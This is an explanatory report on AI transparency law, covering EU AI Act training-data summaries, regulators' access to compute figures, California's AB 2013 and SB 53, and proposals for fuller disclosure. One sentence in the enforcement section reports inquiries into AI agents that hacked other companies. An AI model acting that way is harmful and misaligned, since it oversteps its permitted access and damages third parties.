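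The developers that publish nearly everything usually have different aims or an unusually clean dataset. A nonprofit such as the Allen Institute for AI builds models to enable other people's research, so it counts as a success the public benefit that a company would ignore. StarCoder's developers were the only ones in the 2024 Index to earn points for describing the copyright status, licenses and personal information in their data. They could do so partly because they had assembled the data with those questions in mind. A company that collected its data first and considered the licenses later would find the same disclosure much harder.

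## What the law makes developers reveal, and to whom

Laws in the European Union and California now require developers to disclose some facts about training that they would not volunteer. The public mostly gets broad descriptions of training data, and only regulators get figures for compute. Securities law also made Anthropic's spending on compute public, but it covers companies' finances rather than individual models.

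### The EU's public summary of training data

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) in Europe, wherever the company is based. For each model released since 2 August 2025, the developer must publish a summary of the content used to train it, even if the model is open-source.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that developers fill in. The form covers all stages of training. Developers report the size of their training data by ticking one of three boxes for each modality.

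| Modality | Lowest band | Middle band | Top band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | over 10 trillion |
| Images | under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | over 1 billion |
| Audio, in hours | under 10,000 | 10,000 to 1 million | over 1 million |
| Video, in hours | under 10,000 | 10,000 to 1 million | over 1 million |

The upper limit of the middle band for text is 10,000 times its lower limit, and the top band has no upper limit. Developers measure the data after filtering and before training, so the reported band does not show how often the model trained on each document.

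How much a developer must reveal about its data sources depends on the type of source. It must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3 percent of its public data in a modality, so at most 33 datasets per modality. For pages it scraped itself, it must list the top 10 percent of domain names by amount of content. For a crawl as broad as the one behind C4, with 15.9 million domains, that would be about 1.6 million names. Small companies can list the top 5 percent of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

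The form requires much less detail about licensed data. The developer states only whether it signed licensing deals and for which modalities, because the rightsholders already know about the deals. It must name other private datasets only if they are publicly known. It must also state whether it trained on its users' data and name any models on the market that generated its synthetic data.

The Commission left out the exact mix of data to protect trade secrets. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes that choice. The think tank had proposed exact figures for the size and composition of datasets.

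Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before 2 August 2025, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. If they no longer have some of the information, they can explain the gap instead. The 2027 deadline doesn't apply to GPT-5, which came out on 7 August 2025.

### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI ticked the top size band for all four modalities. It ticked the same text band for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, so readers cannot tell from the summaries whether its text data grew. Kieran Maynard, who compiles these summaries, found six of eleven models in the top text band. That band includes Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with only 3 billion parameters.

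If a developer ticks the top band for training data size, outsiders can at best calculate a minimum for training compute. For example, training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, the bottom of that band, would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a single pass through the data. But outsiders rarely know a closed model's parameter count, and the true amount of data could be many times larger.

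On large public datasets, OpenAI wrote, "The training data for GPT-6 Astra includes text from Common Crawl," but it did not state which snapshots it had used. It also ticked the boxes for public image, audio and video datasets without naming any. Under the 3 percent rule, that is correct only if none of those datasets was large, which would require at least 34 datasets in each modality. This is possible, but it would be surprising in all three.

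The form asks for domain names, but OpenAI described types of website, such as patent repositories, government resources and document-sharing services. The form also asks whether the developer has licensing deals with rightsholders, and offers only "yes" or "no" as answers. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and explained that its partnerships may include access to private archives.

Other answers are more useful. OpenAI named its crawler, GPTBot, so website owners know what to block. It gave the collection period as about March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so the early material presumably came from someone else's crawl. It also disclosed that it may use data from ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Maynard considers the answer about user data the most revealing part of such summaries. OpenAI also said that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 had generated some of the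 synthetic data. Outsiders could previously only guess whether a model like this had been trained on the output of earlier ones, and they still don't know how much of its data those models generated.

### Grades for the published summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents 242 checks for grading these summaries. Each check earns 0, 0.5 or 1 point, weighted by importance. The checks produce a transparency score, for whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness score, for whether readers can find and understand it.

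In January 2026 they found four summaries and one similar document from Microsoft, but none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The summary for the Swiss model Apertus scored highest, with 93 percent for transparency and 97 percent for usefulness. Microsoft's document on Phi-4 scored 33 and 25 percent. Asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

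A developer can score well without revealing much. Bria AI scored 87 percent for transparency, but it trained its image model only on licensed data, and the form requires little information about such data. Graders who see only the document also cannot tell whether its statements are true.

Two of the three researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which has continued the grading. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker listed 80 summaries in early December 2026, 64 of them graded.

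| Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus) | B+ to A | A+ |
| Google | C+ | C |
| xAI | C to C+ | C |
| OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Midjourney | D | D+ |

All six summaries with an A or A+ for transparency came from European developers. The lab also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which it found none, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no summaries from IBM or Writer, the two highest-scoring companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. The list is preliminary, and some models on it may not need their own summary. For example, OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.6 Luna might also cover Sol if Sol is built on Luna.

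The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes the most common faults in the summaries as of 7 August. No developer had named the websites it crawled. Most mentioned Common Crawl without giving the version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. Google published one document for a family of models, even where it had trained them differently.

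### What only regulators see

The AI Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation and give it on request to the authorities, mainly the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. An annex to the Act lists what the documentation must contain, including the parameter count, the compute and time used in training, and energy consumption. Developers must also document the number of data points, where the data came from, and how they selected and filtered it.

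This covers most of what outsiders have to estimate, but the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, so they cannot simply publish the figures. Companies that build products on a model get a shorter set of documents, which does not have to include training compute. Developers of open-source models do not have to keep this documentation unless the model falls under the Act's stricter rules for "systemic risk".

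The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses that threshold or the developer learns that it will. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list does not have to include their compute. At $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilization, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million. Leading models are presumably far above the threshold, so listing them would reveal very little about their compute.

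The Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain how to calculate total training compute, which includes pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Developers can count either operations or chip time. Outsiders use the same two methods, but developers know the inputs. Under the guidelines, estimates should be accurate to within 30 percent, whereas Epoch AI's most reliable label allows a factor of 3 in either direction. The 30 percent margin is realistic, since reasonable ways of counting gave totals about a quarter apart for DeepSeek-V3.

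Developers should make the estimate before a large pretraining run starts, since they have to plan the compute anyway. The AI Office can therefore learn of a run months before the public knows the model exists.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for the result if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. That figure is often secret, and a company that doesn't know it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. If the original took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, the cutoff would be about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A company that didn't know this and used the systemic-risk threshold would have a cutoff of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 50 times lower.

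### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the duties applied but the Commission could not punish violations. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral were still publishing only short descriptions of their data with new models. As of March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries that followed the template, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* in Tech Policy Press. The law requires a summary by the day of release, so OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 was almost three months late at best.

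On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to inspect AI models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026).

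The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm, which represents model developers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. The companies included developers that had not published a data summary or had ignored informal questions. Some of the most advanced developers also had to explain how they protect their models from theft and how much access they give outside evaluators. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request and then impose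 a fine.

The companies' answers are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the AI Office has obtained better data or compute figures. No company seems to have been fined over a missing or vague summary by early December. The best-known inquiries, into OpenAI and Anthropic, concern AI agents that hacked other companies (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

The threat of fines probably led more developers to publish summaries. The lab had found 39 within a week of enforcement, including several from companies that had published none in March. Some developers may have just needed time, since Google and OpenAI had said in January that they were still working out the requirements. Judging by the grades, enforcement has so far increased the number of summaries more than it has improved their content.

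### California's training data law

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. The law covers systems that were released in 2022 or later and are available to Californians. The summary must give the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points in general ranges, and when the developer collected the data. It must also state whether the data includes copyrighted, purchased, personal or synthetic material. The law does not require developers to disclose how much compute they used for training.

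*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* describes how California legislators weakened the bill after industry objected. They required only a high-level summary of the data instead of "a description", allowed ranges instead of exact counts, and added exemptions for uses such as operating aircraft. Unlike the EU, California provides no standard form or size bands, so each developer chooses its own.

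OpenAI's statement lists public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google posted one statement for all its generative AI, from advertising to YouTube and Gemini. In it, Google acknowledges that the datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". Anthropic posted the most detailed statement of the three and tried to cover every item in the law. None of the three statements gives an author enough information to check whether a particular book was in the training data.

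xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law. It argued that AB 2013 forces it to give up trade secrets without compensation, contrary to the Fifth Amendment, and compels speech, contrary to the First. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, so developers still had to comply. xAI has since published EU summaries for Grok 4.5 and another model, which makes it harder to argue that any summary of this kind would destroy its trade secrets. But the EU form protects some details that California's law does not, such as the names of licensed datasets.

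### Safety laws and the revoked federal duty

Newer state laws focus on catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a report with each new model, giving its release date, languages, intended uses and the kinds of output it can produce. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarize their risk assessments. The law does not require developers to disclose how much compute they used or the size or sources of their training data. A published report shows at most, as far as compute is concerned, that the developer considers its model to be above 10²⁶ operations.

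Two similar laws, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027. Neither appears to require developers to publish compute or data figures. Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first for a state law. Auditors may need to see compute records, but that would not make the records public.

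The federal government briefly required companies to report more about compute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required them to tell the government when they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Companies also had to report their security measures and safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and total computing power, which outsiders now estimate from satellite images and electricity figures.

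None of these reports would have been public. The Commerce Department had proposed quarterly reporting but had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### When disclosure misses its aims

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, by a group at Stanford, argues that disclosure laws can fail in three ways. The information may not suit the law's aim (the specification gap), companies may fail to provide it accurately because nobody makes them (the enforcement gap), or it may change nothing (the impact gap).

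The case for a specification gap starts with what each user of the information needs.

| Aim | Minimum information needed |
|---|---|
| Choose a product that avoids personal data | A statement on whether the data includes it |
| Find out whether a particular book or person is in the data | A way to query the training data |
| Check whether the data represents a population | A large random sample or the whole dataset |
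| Check whether test questions were in the data | A way to query the training data |

According to the Stanford group, no current policy requires developers to let people query the training data. The Commission says the EU summary should help copyright holders enforce their rights, but an author cannot learn from the GPT-6 Astra summary whether OpenAI trained the model on a particular novel.

The European Commission answers that the Act requires only a summary and that a list of individual works would go beyond it. As a partial remedy, it recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped content from a particular website. This would come close to what the Stanford group wants, but it is voluntary and would not help an author whose book came from a pirate library.

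The Stanford group illustrates the enforcement gap with food labels. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48 percent of sampled products misstated their vitamin A or C content, yet it later stopped random checks. AB 2013 has the same weakness because it names no enforcement agency. California's general law on unfair competition sets a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $10 billion in turnover would be 120,000 times that, although a California court could count many violations.

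Private plaintiffs cannot easily enforce AB 2013, because they would have to show that they lost money from the missing disclosure, not from the developer's use of their work. A developer could also lose far more in a copyright case by disclosing its training data honestly than it would pay under AB 2013 for disclosing nothing.

In Europe, the largest developers published little until fines became possible, which supports the case for enforcement. But the summaries that followed were still vague, which suggests that stronger enforcement cannot make up for a form that requires too little detail. OpenAI's size bands, for example, would be of little use even if they were accurate.

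The impact gap is harder to test. The Stanford group expects consumers to ignore long disclosures, or to find that every good model relies on similar data. Companies may also over-report to protect themselves. After the United States required labels for sesame, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because reporting too much was less risky for companies than reporting too little. Google's statement that its data "may include" copyrighted material works in much the same way.

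This pessimism may go too far. Few consumers will read the EU summaries, but researchers have already graded dozens of them, and website owners can act on a crawler's name. The Stanford group itself recommends writing disclosures for such intermediaries. A lawsuit followed after Meta named Books3, which shows that specific disclosures can have a large effect and why developers avoid them.

Opponents of disclosure can use the same argument. In its lawsuit, xAI says AB 2013 does not make clear how the information would help consumers, so xAI's competitors would benefit most. The Stanford group draws the opposite conclusion and wants laws with clearer aims, better enforcement and a standard disclosure format. Several of its members also worked on the California policy report by Bommasani and colleagues, which argues that requiring transparency can improve accountability, competition and public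 trust.

### Proposals for more

The simplest change would be to ask for more precise public figures, as Open Future proposed. Narrower bands, such as 10 to 20 and 20 to 50 trillion tokens, would at least distinguish a small open model from a leading commercial one. They would also give rivals a rough idea of how much data a developer had used. Each developer now publishes its own summary, and Blankvoort and colleagues found the summaries hard to locate, so a central register would also help.

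Regulators could keep each company's compute figure confidential and publish aggregates. A total would not always protect the companies, because so few train the largest models. Suppose three developers report runs of 5, 3 and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the regulator publishes the total of 10 × 10²⁶. The first developer can subtract its own run and learn that its two rivals used 5 × 10²⁶ between them. If the regulator published only the number of models in each range, such as 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, rivals would learn much less, but forecasters could still check whether Epoch AI's list had missed the largest runs. The AI Office can already request the figures it would need to publish such counts for models on the European market.

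Training compute figures are comparable only if developers use a standard method of counting. The EU includes the compute used to generate synthetic data. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, but does not mention synthetic data. A developer could therefore correctly report different totals for the same model under the two sets of rules. An agreed method would solve that problem, but developers would still have other reasons for secrecy.

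Audits could catch false or careless figures. An auditor could compare a compute total with chip logs and electricity bills, and search the training data for a sample of books or websites. This would be expensive, and few government agencies have the necessary experts. The Stanford group also suggests research on cryptographic methods that would let a developer publish a digital fingerprint of its dataset before training and later prove that it had used only that data. These methods are still too slow for large models. A fingerprint also changes completely if a single character in the dataset changes, so it cannot show whether the dataset contains a slightly different copy of a book.

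Other proposals would let officials see more without making the figures public. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside leading AI companies. Martino Lena argues that access is not enough, because companies partly decide for themselves what counts as safe and what counts as a conclusive test, and she proposes a public classification of those choices. The same approach would suit compute figures, which mean little unless the developer states which runs they include.

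### The laws compared

| Law | Compute | Dataset size and modalities | Data sources | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, public summary | Nothing | One of three bands per modality | Large public datasets, top scraped domains, general descriptions of the rest | The public |
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Training FLOP, training time and energy | Number of data points and main characteristics | Origin, selection and filtering | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
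| EU AI Act, notification | Evidence that training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP | Nothing | Nothing | The Commission, which lists the models publicly |
| California AB 2013 | Nothing | General ranges chosen by the developer, and types of data | High-level summary of sources or owners | The public |
| California SB 53 | No figure; applies above 10²⁶ operations | Nothing about training data | Nothing | The public sees safety frameworks and model reports |
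| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Apparently no figure | Apparently nothing | Apparently nothing | The public sees safety frameworks |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Apparently no figure | Apparently nothing | Apparently nothing | The public sees safety frameworks; auditors see more from 2028 |
| US executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; power of large clusters | Nothing | Nothing | The federal government |
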